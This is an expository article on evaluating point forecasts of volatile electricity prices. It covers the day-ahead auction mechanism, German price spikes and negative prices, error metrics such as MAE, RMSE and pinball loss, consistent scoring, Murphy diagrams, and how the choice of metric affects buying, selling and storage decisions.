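# Evaluating Point Forecasts of Volatile Prices: Error Metrics, Leaderboards and Market Decisions

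## Volatile prices, point forecasts and average error

A point forecast is a single number predicted for an unknown quantity, such as the price of electricity between eight and nine tomorrow evening. The usual way to compare forecasts is to average how far they missed the actual prices, and the most common such average is the mean absolute error (MAE). The choice of average matters little for a quantity that changes gradually. But some prices jump to ten times their normal level for an hour or fall below zero, and for these the forecast with the smallest average error can be a poor guide to buying, selling or storing.

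Researchers have studied the problem most closely in electricity markets. Supply and demand on a grid both depend on the weather and must match at every moment, and storage is still scarce. *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, a review by Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), describes short-lived and mostly unanticipated price spikes of up to two orders of magnitude.

### How a day-ahead auction sets the price

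The reference price for electricity in most of Europe comes from an auction that takes place once a day. Buyers and sellers submit bids for every delivery period of the next day until a deadline around noon, the gate closure. For each period the exchange then stacks the offers to sell from cheapest to dearest and the bids to buy from highest to lowest. The price is the point where the two curves cross, and everyone who trades pays or receives that same price. German auctions used to produce 24 hourly prices a day. Since 1 October 2025, as SMARD's *15-minute wholesale prices available* records, they have produced one for each quarter of an hour, so 96. (SMARD is the public data platform of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's energy regulator.)

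Losing some wind power can raise the price sharply. Suppose that in one hour wind and solar farms offer 20 gigawatts (GW) at €0 per megawatt-hour (MWh), lignite plants 15 GW at €60, gas plants 15 GW at €110, and a few old turbines 5 GW at €250. If buyers want 45 GW whatever the price, the gas plants are the most expensive ones needed, so they set the price at €110, which the wind farms also receive. If wind output is 7 GW lower, the old turbines have to run, and the price for all 45 GW more than doubles to €250.

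Bidders must commit before they know the auction prices. A retailer with customers on fixed tariffs decides how much to buy in the auction and how much to leave for the intraday market, where trading continues until minutes before delivery. The owner of a gas plant needs to know whether high prices for a few evening hours will cover the cost of starting it up. A battery operator wants to know which periods will be cheap and which expensive. On the morning of the auction, they all have today's prices, set in the previous day's auction, and usually the grid operators' forecasts of demand, wind and solar generation. They must use these to forecast prices 12 to 38 hours ahead.

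Maciejowska and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate by Tao Hong that a utility with a peak load of 5 GW saves about $1.5 million a year by improving its day-ahead demand forecasts by 1%, and that adding price forecasts doubles the saving. Such an estimate assumes a fairly steady relationship between accuracy and money saved.

### Spikes and negative prices

Germany publishes good figures on how volatile these prices are. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from SMARD's *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026), those for early 2026 from SMARD's *Net export of electricity in the first quarter*, and those for the spring from SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026).

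| German day-ahead price | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (€/MWh) | 78.51 | 89.32 | 102.17 | 95.21 |
| Lowest (€/MWh) | −135.45 | −250.32 | −13.31 | −500.00 |
| Highest (€/MWh) | 936.28 | 583.40 | 429.36 | 747.10 |
| Periods below zero | 5.2% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Periods above €300 | 0.47% | 0.46% | 0.14% | 0.98% |

The first two columns show hourly prices and the last two show quarter-hourly prices, so the extremes are not quite comparable, because an hourly price smooths out changes within the hour. On an hourly basis, 573 of the 8,760 prices in 2025 were negative, compared with 457 in 2024.

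The two full years had almost the same number of hours above €300, 41 and then 40, yet the highest price was more than €350 apart. Someone who had learned from 2024 how often spikes come would have been right about 2025 and still badly wrong about how high they go. (Statisticians measure how slowly such extremes thin out with a number called the tail index.)

Most spikes start with a high residual load, the part of demand that wind and solar do not cover. The higher it is, the more expensive the offers the auction has to accept. But residual load alone does not predict the price. On 24 June 2026, during a heatwave, the price reached €747.10 between 8.45pm and 9pm. Residual load that month peaked at just over 50 GW on some evenings. In November 2025 it had reached about 64 GW, yet prices were lower. SMARD attributes the difference to plant availability and start-up costs. Operators schedule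 maintenance for the summer, so fewer plants were available, and those that ran often started up only for the evening and had to recover their start-up costs in a few hours. A forecaster who relied on the winter relationship between residual load and price would have missed the June spike.

The 2024 peak was so extreme that the Bundesnetzagentur and the German competition authority investigated it and other peaks that winter for market abuse. They found no evidence of abuse.

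Negative prices come from the other end of the stack, when a lot of inflexible generation meets little demand. Some plants cost more to stop and restart than they lose by paying buyers for a few hours, and some solar installations feed in whatever they produce. The price then falls until enough sellers drop out. This usually happens on a sunny weekend or public holiday. According to SMARD, the low of 2025 came between 1pm and 2pm on a Sunday in May. The −€500 price of 2026 came on 1 May, a holiday in most of Europe, under an almost cloudless sky. According to *Market Report 2026* (2026) by Amprion, one of Germany's grid operators, new arrangements in 2025 for switching off solar plants at negative prices have eased the problem somewhat.

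Prices below zero also ended forecasters' standard practice of taking the logarithm of prices to dampen spikes, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* that other transformations have since replaced it.

Prices spiked again in the autumn of 2026. Brendel and Wertz (2026), in *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses*, reported German quarter-hourly prices above €600 on 9 November, when the daily average was €345.64. Enkhardt (2026), in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*, reported a peak of €994.19 on 3 December and an average of €558.05, the highest daily average since autumn 2022. *Dunkelflaute* is the German word for a dark spell with no wind.

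### From a distribution to one number

A forecaster rarely believes in one exact price. Before the auction, she may see an 80% chance that ordinary gas plants will set tomorrow's eight o'clock price at €110 and a 20% chance that scarcity will push it to €400. Those outcomes and their probabilities are her predictive distribution. A real distribution covers many more prices, but its probability can still be concentrated at a few of them. Maciejowska and colleagues cite work by Florian Ziel and Rick Steinert, who studied German supply and demand curves and found such concentrations at certain round prices.

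To give a point forecast she has to reduce the distribution to one number, and there are several honest ways to do it.

- The mean weights each price by its probability: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 400 = €168. She is certain that this exact price will not occur.
- The median is the price that the outcome is as likely to fall below as above. When the distribution has lumps, it is the lowest price with at least half the probability at or below it, here €110.
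- A quantile generalises the median. The quantile at level 0.9 is the lowest price with at least 90% of the probability at or below it, here €400. The median is the quantile at level 0.5.

So the forecast for the same hour, based on the same beliefs, could be €110, €168 or €400. Maciejowska and colleagues point out that most studies treat a point forecast as the mean, though nothing requires this. Many forecasters publish a number without saying which statistic it is.

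### Three error measures on five prices

Write $y_i$ for the actual price in period $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast, and $N$ for the number of periods. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares (that average is the mean squared error, MSE) and takes the square root to get back to euros:

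$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Pinball loss charges different rates for forecasting too low and too high. The level $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets the rates:

$$\text{Pinball}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(\tau (y_i - \hat{y}_i),\ (\tau - 1)(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\big)$$

Forecasters use pinball loss to score quantile forecasts. At $\tau = 0.9$, each euro by which the forecast is too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and each euro by which it is too high adds 0.1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the weights are equal and the average loss is half the MAE. With a high $\tau$, pinball loss also suits a buyer who loses far more from an unexpectedly high price than from an unexpectedly low one.

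Here are all three on five invented hours from one sunny day with an evening spike, in €/MWh:

| Hour | Price | Forecast | Miss (price − forecast) | Absolute | Squared | Pinball, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2pm | −10 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 4–5pm | 40 | 50 | −10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 6–7pm | 110 | 100 | +10 | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 8–9pm | 400 | 200 | +200 | 200 | 40,000 | 180 |
| 10–11pm | 100 | 110 | −10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
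| Average | | | | **48** | **8,080** | **38.4** |

The MAE is €48, the RMSE is about €90 (the square root of 8,080), and the pinball loss is €38.40. All three are far above €10, the size of the error in four of the five hours, because of the spike. It accounts for 83% of the total absolute error, 94% of the pinball loss and 99% of the squared error.

### What makes a forecast good

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1993 essay *What Is a Good Forecast?* distinguishes three things that people often confuse. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

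Murphy was writing about weather, but his terms also apply to prices. If someone asks the forecaster above for a mean, and she reports €110 instead of €168 because she knows the judges will use MAE, which favours the median, her forecast is not consistent in Murphy's sense. MAE, RMSE and pinball loss all measure quality. Assessing value also requires knowing who is using the forecast and what for.

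Take a second forecast for the same five hours. It is exactly right in four of them and gives €175 for the spike. Its MAE is €45, slightly better than the €48 of the first forecast. Now suppose a factory manager has to decide in the morning, before the auction, whether to stop a production line between eight and nine that evening. Stopping costs the factory €180 for every megawatt-hour it does not use. A manager with the first forecast sees €200, stops the line and avoids a price of €400. With the second forecast the manager sees €175, keeps the line running and ends up €220 per megawatt-hour worse off. The forecast with the lower MAE was the worse one to have. (Its RMSE is about €101 against €90, so RMSE happens to side with the factory here.)

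The example uses a stopping cost of €180 because it falls between the two forecasts. If stopping had cost €100 or €300, both forecasts would have led to the same decision and had equal value. The gap between quality and value therefore depends on the user's costs as well as on the forecasts, and costs differ between users. What follows covers where this gap comes from, how wide it gets on real prices, and how to test for it.

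MAE and RMSE still became the standard, mostly for practical reasons. Anyone with the forecasts and the published prices can compute them, without a power plant or a trading strategy, and both are in euros per megawatt-hour. Ordinary regression also minimises squared error, so that measure was in use from the start. Absolute and squared error dominate training too. *Deep Learning for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Yu, Bunn and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 day-ahead studies since 2018, of which 21 trained their models on MAE or MSE and five did not state what they used. Lago and colleagues complain that the field's accuracy metrics are sometimes inadequate and that they differ between studies. That inconsistency gives new authors a reason to report MAE and RMSE, so that readers can compare results.

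## Choosing a metric: which forecast each one rewards

The forecaster who saw an 80% chance of €110 and a 20% chance of €400 could honestly have reported €110, €168 or €400. Each is the best report under one error measure and a poor one under the others. Anyone who announces a metric is therefore asking for a particular statistic, even if they don't mean to.

### What minimises each error

Write $Y$ for the unknown price, $x$ for the forecast and $\mu$ for the mean of the forecaster's predictive distribution. Her expected squared error splits into two parts:

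$$E[(Y-x)^2] = E[(Y-\mu)^2] + (x-\mu)^2$$

The first part is the variance of the price, which no forecast can change. The second is zero only when $x = \mu$. So under squared error she should report the mean, because any other number adds the square of its distance from the mean to her expected error. In the example, reporting €168 gives an expected squared error of 13,456 and reporting €110 gives 16,820. The difference of 3,364 is the square of 58, the distance between the two forecasts. Taking the square root of the average does not change the order of the forecasts, so RMSE rewards the mean too.

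If she is scored on absolute error, raising her forecast by one euro reduces the error by a euro when the price is above the forecast and increases it by a euro when the price is at or below it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers her expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, so her best forecast is the median. In the example, the median is €110 and gives an expected absolute error of €58, compared with €92.80 for the mean.

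Pinball loss works the same way with unequal weights. Let $F(x)$ be the probability of a price at or below $x$. Raising the forecast by a euro saves $\tau$ with probability $1-F(x)$ and costs $1-\tau$ with probability $F(x)$. The expected loss changes by

$$(1-\tau)F(x) - \tau(1-F(x)) = F(x) - \tau$$

This is negative until $F(x)$ reaches $\tau$, which is where the quantile at level $\tau$ lies.

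The median does not depend on the height of the spike. If the scarcity price were €4,000 instead of €400, the median would still be €110, while the mean would rise from €168 to €888. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out that when a distribution is symmetric, the mean and median coincide, so the same forecast is best under both MAE and RMSE. Electricity prices on a tight winter evening are far from symmetric, with a long tail of high prices. On a sunny holiday the long tail can be on the low side, which puts the mean below the median.

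### A five per cent chance of a spike

A more extreme example shows what this does to a buyer. Tomorrow evening's price will be €50 with probability 0.95 and €1,000 with probability 0.05. The median is €50 and the mean is €97.50. These are the expected scores of three possible forecasts:

| Forecast (€/MWh) | MAE | RMSE | Pinball, τ = 0.9 | Pinball, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (median) | **47.50** | 212.4 | **42.75** | 47.03 |
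| 97.50 (mean) | 90.25 | **207.0** | 45.13 | 45.13 |
| 1,000 (spike price) | 902.50 | 925.9 | 90.25 | **9.03** |

The mean forecast can lead to a better purchase than the median forecast, even though its MAE is almost twice as high. Suppose a supplier offers a buyer the same electricity at a fixed price of €80. A buyer who relies on the median forecast of €50 declines and pays the auction price, which averages €97.50. A buyer who relies on the mean forecast accepts the offer and pays €17.50 less on average.

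The best forecast at the 90% level is still €50, because the price has a 95% probability of being €50. At the 99% level, the best forecast is €1,000. A buyer who used that as her price estimate would accept an offer of €900, but the estimate she needs is between €50 and €1,000.

Worse, MAE does not reward knowing when the risk is high. Suppose half of all evenings are calm, with an 8% chance of the €1,000 price, and the other half are windy, with a 2% chance. The mean price is €126 on calm evenings and €69 on windy ones. A buyer who knows this takes the €80 offer only on calm evenings and pays €74.50 on average, compared with €80 for always accepting and €97.50 for never accepting. Yet the median and the 90% quantile are €50 on both kinds of evening, so telling them apart does not improve the best expected score under MAE or pinball loss at 0.9. Under squared error, forecasting the two means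 instead of a constant €97.50 lowers the expected score by 812, the square of the €28.50 gap between each mean and €97.50.

### Consistent metrics and elicitable statistics

Statisticians have a general vocabulary for this. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, restate the standard definitions. A metric $S(x,y)$ is consistent for a statistic if, for every predictive distribution in the class under study, reporting the true value $t$ of that statistic gives an expected score at least as good as any other report:

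$$E[S(t,Y)] \le E[S(x,Y)] \quad \text{for all } x$$

A metric is strictly consistent for a statistic if forecasting that statistic, and nothing else, minimizes the metric's expected value. A statistic is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent metric exists for it. The mean and every quantile, including the median, are elicitable. Some popular statistics, such as conditional value-at-risk (the average of the worst outcomes), are not. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, compare forecasts of conditional value-at-risk jointly with forecasts of the matching quantile.

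Squared error is only one of many metrics that reward the mean. By a theorem that Leonard Savage proved in 1971, and subject to mild smoothness conditions, the metrics consistent for the mean are exactly the Bregman functions:

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$$

Here $\phi$ is any convex function (one that curves upwards). The score is the gap, at the actual price $y$, between the curve and the tangent drawn at the forecast $x$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t^2$ gives squared error, and $\phi(t) = -\log t$ gives QLIKE, which *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes as a regular choice for forecasts of financial variance. QLIKE requires positive numbers, so it can't score prices below zero. Savage also showed that squared error is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman function that depends on the forecast error alone.

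For a quantile at level $\tau$ the consistent metrics are the generalised piecewise linear functions:

$$S(x,y) = (\mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\} - \tau)\,(g(x) - g(y))$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when the forecast $x$ is at or above the price $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is any function that never decreases. Pinball loss is the case $g(t) = t$.

Two metrics that are consistent for the same statistic can still rank real forecasts differently. A perfect forecaster should report the same value under either metric, but real forecasters make different errors, and the metrics penalize those errors differently. Tyralis and Papacharalampous conclude that an evaluator should name both the statistic and the metric.

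Forecasters can also change the target by accident when they transform prices to reduce the effect of spikes before fitting a model, then transform the forecasts back. A model that minimises squared error on transformed prices targets the mean of the transformed price, and converting that mean back into euros does not give the mean price. Tyralis and Papacharalampous call the result a transformed expectation. One common transformation is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also accepts negative ones. Applying it to the raw prices in the €50-or-€1,000 example gives a forecast of about €58, much closer to the median than to the mean of €97.50, even though the modeller used squared error throughout.

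*The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025), a study of German day-ahead prices, makes a smaller slip in where it takes the square root. Its reported RMSE pools all squared errors before taking the root, which is fine, but its significance tests compare RMSEs computed separately for each day. Averaging these daily values gives an average distance between a day's 24 forecasts and its 24 prices, and the forecast that minimises an expected distance is a multivariate version of the median. The headline score and the test therefore reward different forecasts.

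### How an informed forecaster lost to a constant

The best-known demonstration that a mismatched metric can mislead is a simulation by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, generated a volatile daily asset value as the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero. The variance of that number changes from day to day according to

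$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05$$

where $Z_{t-1}$ is the previous day's draw. Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, as in financial markets, and in the long run the asset value averages 1.

Three forecasters predict the next day's value. The statistician knows the process and the current variance $\sigma_t^2$, which is also the true mean of tomorrow's value, and she reports it. The optimist says 5 every day. The pessimist says 0.05 every day, a twentieth of the long-run average. Nobody would dispute that the statistician is the most skilled. Over 100,000 forecasts their average scores were:

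| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

On absolute error the pessimist comes out narrowly ahead, having used no information whatever.

This happens because the square of a normally distributed number is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean. The statistician's forecast was above the outcome on about 68% of days, and absolute error penalises her on each of those days for reporting the mean. The pessimist's forecast was too low on about four days in five, but the typical outcome was low too, so most of the misses were small. On the rare days with large outcomes, the pessimist missed by more than the statistician did, but absolute error does not penalise those days heavily enough to separate the two.

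Gneiting then added a fourth competitor, Mr. Bayes, who knows what the statistician knows and also knows the metric. Under absolute error, he multiplies her forecast by 0.455 and scores 0.86, clearly better than the pessimist. The statistician knew enough to win, but she lost because she forecast the mean and absolute error rewards forecasting the median.

Real evaluations often leave this open. An organiser asks for "a forecast", participants send in whichever statistic their software produces, and the organiser ranks them by whichever error is customary. Gneiting's advice is to do one of two things in advance: publish the metric, so that forecasters can tailor their reports to it, or name an elicitable statistic and score it with a consistent metric. Either would have saved the statistician. (He also found that percentage errors, popular in business, reward severe underforecasting.)

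### Whose costs a metric adds up

Consistency determines which statistic a metric rewards, but not whether a buyer or seller should want that statistic. To address that question, *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) breaks the metrics down into the costs of simple decisions.

Take a buyer who needs one megawatt-hour and has an offer at a fixed price $\theta$. She accepts if her forecast $x$ is above $\theta$ and otherwise buys at the auction price $y$. Her regret is how much more she pays than someone who knew the auction price in advance. If the forecast and the price are on the same side of $\theta$, she has made the cheaper choice and her regret is zero. If $\theta$ lies between them she has chosen wrongly and loses the distance from $\theta$ to the actual price:

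$$S_\theta(x,y) = \begin{cases} |y-\theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ehm and colleagues call this an elementary score. Now add up the regret over every possible offer. With a forecast of €200 and a price of €400, offers below €200 and above €400 cause no regret. For the offers in between she declines when she should have accepted. The regret is €200 for an offer just above €200 and shrinks steadily to nothing at €400. The total is the area of a triangle with base 200 and height 200, which is 20,000, or half the squared error:

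$$\int S_\theta(x,y)\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-x)^2$$

Half the squared error equals a buyer's total regret over all possible fixed-price offers. The same holds for a seller, with the decisions reversed.

Absolute error is the total regret of a gambler who bets one euro at even odds on whether the price will end up above or below each threshold $\theta$. He bets "above" if the forecast is above $\theta$. When he is wrong, his regret is the same whether the price missed the threshold by a cent or by €900. Setting that regret at one unit and summing over all thresholds gives the distance between forecast and price, which is the absolute error. If the odds are uneven, so that he loses a stake $a$ when the price stays below the threshold and gains $b$ when it exceeds it, he should bet "above" whenever the price's quantile at level $b/(a+b)$ is above $\theta$. Summing those regrets gives pinball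 loss, up to a constant factor.

Few participants in an electricity market resemble the gambler. A buyer who turns down a fixed price pays the full amount of any spike that follows.

Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every metric consistent for the mean is a weighted sum of the buyer's regrets, and every metric consistent for a quantile is a weighted sum of the gambler's. Metrics within one family differ only in how much weight they put on each $\theta$. Squared error weights all offers equally, including those at prices no supplier would quote. A buyer whose offers always fall between €60 and €120 could count only the regret in that range. That metric would still be consistent for the mean, but not strictly, because it would not distinguish between two forecasts above €120.

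### Murphy diagrams

Instead of choosing weights, an evaluator can plot each forecaster's average regret, measured by the elementary score, as a curve against $\theta$. Lower values are better. Ehm and colleagues call the plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar charts for weather forecasts in the 1970s.

The five invented hours from the previous section make a small example. Forecast A missed four ordinary hours by €10 each and predicted €200 for the €400 spike. Forecast B was exactly right in the four ordinary hours and predicted €175 for the spike. Their curves, in average regret per megawatt-hour over the five hours, look like this:

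| Fixed price θ (€/MWh) | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 0 | rises from 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 40 to 50 | rises from 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 100 to 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 175 to 200 | 0 | falls from 45 to 40 |
| 200 to 400 | falls from 40 to 0 | falls from 40 to 0 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

B is slightly better for a user whose alternative costs around €0, €45 or €105. A is far better for one whose alternative costs between €175 and €200, such as the factory manager, who could stop the production line for €180. The area under each curve is half the mean squared error, 4,040 for A and 5,062.5 for B.

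The table also shows why B has the lower MAE. The gambler cares only about how wide a range of thresholds each forecast gets wrong. A's four small misses cover €40 of thresholds, while B's extra miss on the spike covers €25. In money terms, though, the €25 between €175 and €200 matters much more, because a wrong decision there costs more than €200, while one in the ordinary hours costs at most €10.

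When one forecaster's curve is at or below another's everywhere, the lower one dominates. It is at least as good under every metric consistent for that statistic, and so for every buyer of this type, whatever offers she receives. An evaluator has to check only finitely many values of $\theta$, because the curves can change direction only at the forecasts and the actual prices. In theory, dominance should be common, because when two forecasters make ideal use of their information and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed one dominates. Real forecasters fall short of that ideal, so curves often cross.

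Ehm and colleagues found both patterns in economic data. They compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model based on interest rates, using forecasts of whether the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, for 186 quarters. The professionals had the lower curve at every threshold, although the difference was statistically clear only at low ones. For US inflation over 129 quarters, the professionals' curve crossed that of a consumer survey, with the professionals doing better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones. The consumers' advantage may reflect the years of high inflation up to 1992, when their higher forecasts were closer. The uncertainty bands around the difference included zero at every threshold, so the crossing may be due to chance. Anyone evaluating price forecasts should add the same bands before giving much weight to a crossing.

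### The argument from linear profits

Lago and colleagues, however, make a practical argument for absolute error in their guidelines for electricity price forecasting. They argue that in most trading applications, costs and profits depend linearly on the price and on the forecast error, so a linear metric represents the user's risk better than a quadratic one. They concede that absolute error evaluates forecasts of the median, and that one of their two benchmark models, a regression called LEAR, minimises squared error and therefore forecasts the mean.

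Their premise about prices is mostly right, but it leads to the mean. Suppose a user chooses quantities $w$ to buy in each hour (negative for sales) before knowing the prices $Y$, and pays $w \cdot Y$. Because the quantities are fixed when the prices arrive, the expected cost is

$$E[w \cdot Y] = w \cdot E[Y]$$

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, build their framework for decisions under uncertain costs on this identity. To find the plan with the lowest expected cost, the user needs only the mean of each hour's price distribution. If charging at noon costs €60 per megawatt-hour, a battery owner using the median forecast for the €50-or-€1,000 evening expects a loss of €10 per megawatt-hour and leaves the battery idle. The mean forecast implies a profit of €37.50, which is what the owner would earn on average, ignoring energy losses in the battery.

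A payoff that is linear in the price is easily confused with a loss that is linear in the forecast error. For the buyer with a fixed-price offer, the auction bill is linear in the price, but a forecast error costs her money only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of $\theta$. Her loss is then the distance from $\theta$ to the price, however far off the forecast was. A larger error puts more possible offers between the forecast and the price, and it also increases the largest loss among them. These two effects multiply, so adding up linear payoffs over possible offers leads to a quadratic metric.

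Some losses are linear in the signed error. A retailer who sets tomorrow's tariff equal to her price forecast gains one euro per megawatt-hour for each euro the forecast is too high and loses one for each euro it is too low. Over a year, gains and losses offset each other, so her average result per megawatt-hour is the average signed error. If she always quotes the median of a price that sometimes spikes upward, she loses money on average, because the spikes pull the mean price above the median.

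Lago and colleagues' argument does hold when the user's cost is proportional to the absolute error. Suppose a company has to set aside cash each morning for the next day's electricity purchases, and a euro left idle and a euro short both cost it two cents. Its total cost for each megawatt-hour is then two cents times the absolute error in euros, so it should set aside the median, and MAE measures the error that determines its cost. Such users exist, but their problem differs from deciding whether to buy, sell or store.

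The mean is not always the right forecast either. The identity assumes a risk-neutral user, who is indifferent between a certain cost of €97.50 and a gamble with that average. *Smart Surrogate Losses for Contextual Stochastic Linear Optimization with Robust Constraints* (2025) uses the mean for the cost to be minimised, but it also covers limits that the user must respect with a set probability, and the mean is not enough for those. Ehm and colleagues show that an investor who pays tax on profits but cannot fully deduct losses needs an expectile, a statistic that generalises the mean by weighting outcomes above and below it differently, just as a quantile generalises the median. With a 50% tax on profits and no deduction for losses, the investor needs the expectile at level one third, which is below the mean.

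Does the choice change rankings on real prices? Lago and colleagues say that their RMSE results are qualitatively the same as those for MAE, and in three of their five markets that is true. In the other two it is not. Their comparison includes an ensemble of neural networks trained on absolute error and an ensemble of LEAR models trained on squared error:

| Market | Networks, MAE | LEAR, MAE | Networks, RMSE | LEAR, RMSE |
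|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | **5.82** | 6.14 | 16.13 | **15.97** |
| France | **3.91** | 3.98 | 11.74 | **10.68** |
| Germany | **3.44** | 3.61 | **6.00** | 6.51 |

In France the networks have a 2% advantage on MAE and the LEAR ensemble has a 9% advantage on RMSE. A risk-neutral buyer there would have reason to prefer the LEAR ensemble, even though it ranks second on MAE. Theory predicts this pattern for models trained on different losses, but the two model types differ in many other ways, so the training loss may not be the cause. The French RMSE gap may also depend on very few hours, because a handful of extreme ones can change an RMSE substantially.

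Rankings probably agree more often when every candidate aims at the same statistic. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* takes the opposite position to Lago and colleagues, using RMSE as its main metric on the grounds that the expected price is usually what matters in markets. It tests 392 variants of two regressions, all fitted with the same method, on six years of German prices. Adding probabilistic forecasts of demand and renewable output improves RMSE by up to 13.3% and MAE by up to 11.6%, and the two metrics lead to much the same conclusions.

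Practice in 2026 is still divided. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) reports both metrics, describing RMSE as the usual one for the conditional mean and MAE as less sensitive to large errors. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) uses MAE for its point forecasts because it is robust to price spikes. Robustness is a sound reason to choose MAE when a limited test period would make other scores less stable. But in the two-outcome example, a forecast tuned to MAE leaves out the spike, which accounts for €50 of the €97.50 that the buyer pays on average.

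For a risk-neutral user who buys, sells or stores, the sensible default is to request forecasts of the mean and score them with squared error, reporting MAE as well for comparison with other studies. If some candidate models were trained on absolute error, the evaluator should say so, because scoring by squared error puts them at a disadvantage unrelated to how much predictive information they capture.

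### When pinball loss is the actual cost

Pinball loss measures the money lost to forecast errors when errors in the two directions cost different amounts per unit. The standard case in electricity concerns the volume a wind farm sells, not the price. The owner offers a quantity in the day-ahead auction, and the farm then produces more or less than that. Under dual-price settlement, the grid operator charges one price for a shortfall and pays another for a surplus, and both can be worse for the owner than the day-ahead price. *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025) expresses the owner's profit as revenue the owner cannot influence, minus penalties for deviating from the offer. The best offer therefore minimises the expected penalties.

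Say a missing megawatt-hour costs the owner €30 more than the day-ahead price and a surplus one earns €10 less. If the owner offers one megawatt-hour too little, the loss is €10, and if the owner offers one too much, it is €30. That is exactly 40 times the pinball loss at level

$$\tau = \frac{10}{10+30} = 0.25$$

The owner should offer the 25% quantile of the forecast distribution of output, a figure that actual output will exceed three times out of four. This is the newsvendor problem, named after a newsagent who must decide how many papers to order when unsold copies and missed sales cost different amounts. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) treats wind trading this way, and *Wind Energy* (2013), a review of wind power forecasting, notes that the right quantile level depends on predicted penalties, which change from hour to hour. A pinball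 loss at one fixed level therefore only approximates the owner's bill over a year. An evaluator who has the penalties can use the actual level for each hour instead.

The value of a better wind forecast depends on the settlement rule. When the grid operator applies a single price to surpluses and shortfalls, a deviation that loses money in one direction would gain money in the other. *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (2017) shows that the offer with the highest expected profit then depends only on whether the expected balancing price is above or below the day-ahead price. The wind farm's owner offers either full capacity or nothing, whatever the forecast of wind output. A better quantile forecast of that output would therefore bring the owner no extra expected profit, even if it halved the pinball loss.

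Pinball loss can apply to prices, as it does for the company that sets aside cash. If an idle euro costs the company one cent and a missing euro costs nine, because it has to borrow in a hurry, its cost is ten cents times the pinball loss at level 0.9. On the evening with a 5% chance of €1,000, it should therefore set aside the 90% quantile, €50 per megawatt-hour, even though that forecast was useless to the buyer with the €80 offer. Setting aside €50 costs the company about €4.28 per megawatt-hour on average, compared with about €9.03 for setting aside the full €1,000.

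The level should come from a ratio of costs like these, but researchers more often choose conventional levels. *A distributional modelling approach*, for example, scores its forecasts at 1%, 5%, 95% and 99%. Such scores help check whether a model describes the tails of the distribution well. The 99% score measures a user's cost only if that user loses 99 times as much from a forecast one euro too low as from one a euro too high.

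## What a few extreme prices do to an average error

The forecasters in the examples so far knew the probabilities, so they could calculate expected scores exactly. An evaluator has only the forecasts, the prices and the average error over a year or two. When errors in a few hours make up much of that average, the next year's average can be very different, and the ranking of the models can change too.

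### The tail index

How much a handful of hours can matter depends on how fast large errors thin out. For many volatile quantities, the probability of an error $e$ larger than $x$ falls roughly as a power of $x$ once $x$ is large:

$$P(|e| > x) \approx C\,x^{-a}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and the exponent $a$ is the tail index. If $a$ is 3, errors above €200 are an eighth as common as errors above €100, and the same ratio holds for each further doubling. If $a$ is 1.5, the ratio is more than a third, so a lower index means a heavier tail. The tail of a normal distribution falls faster than any power law.

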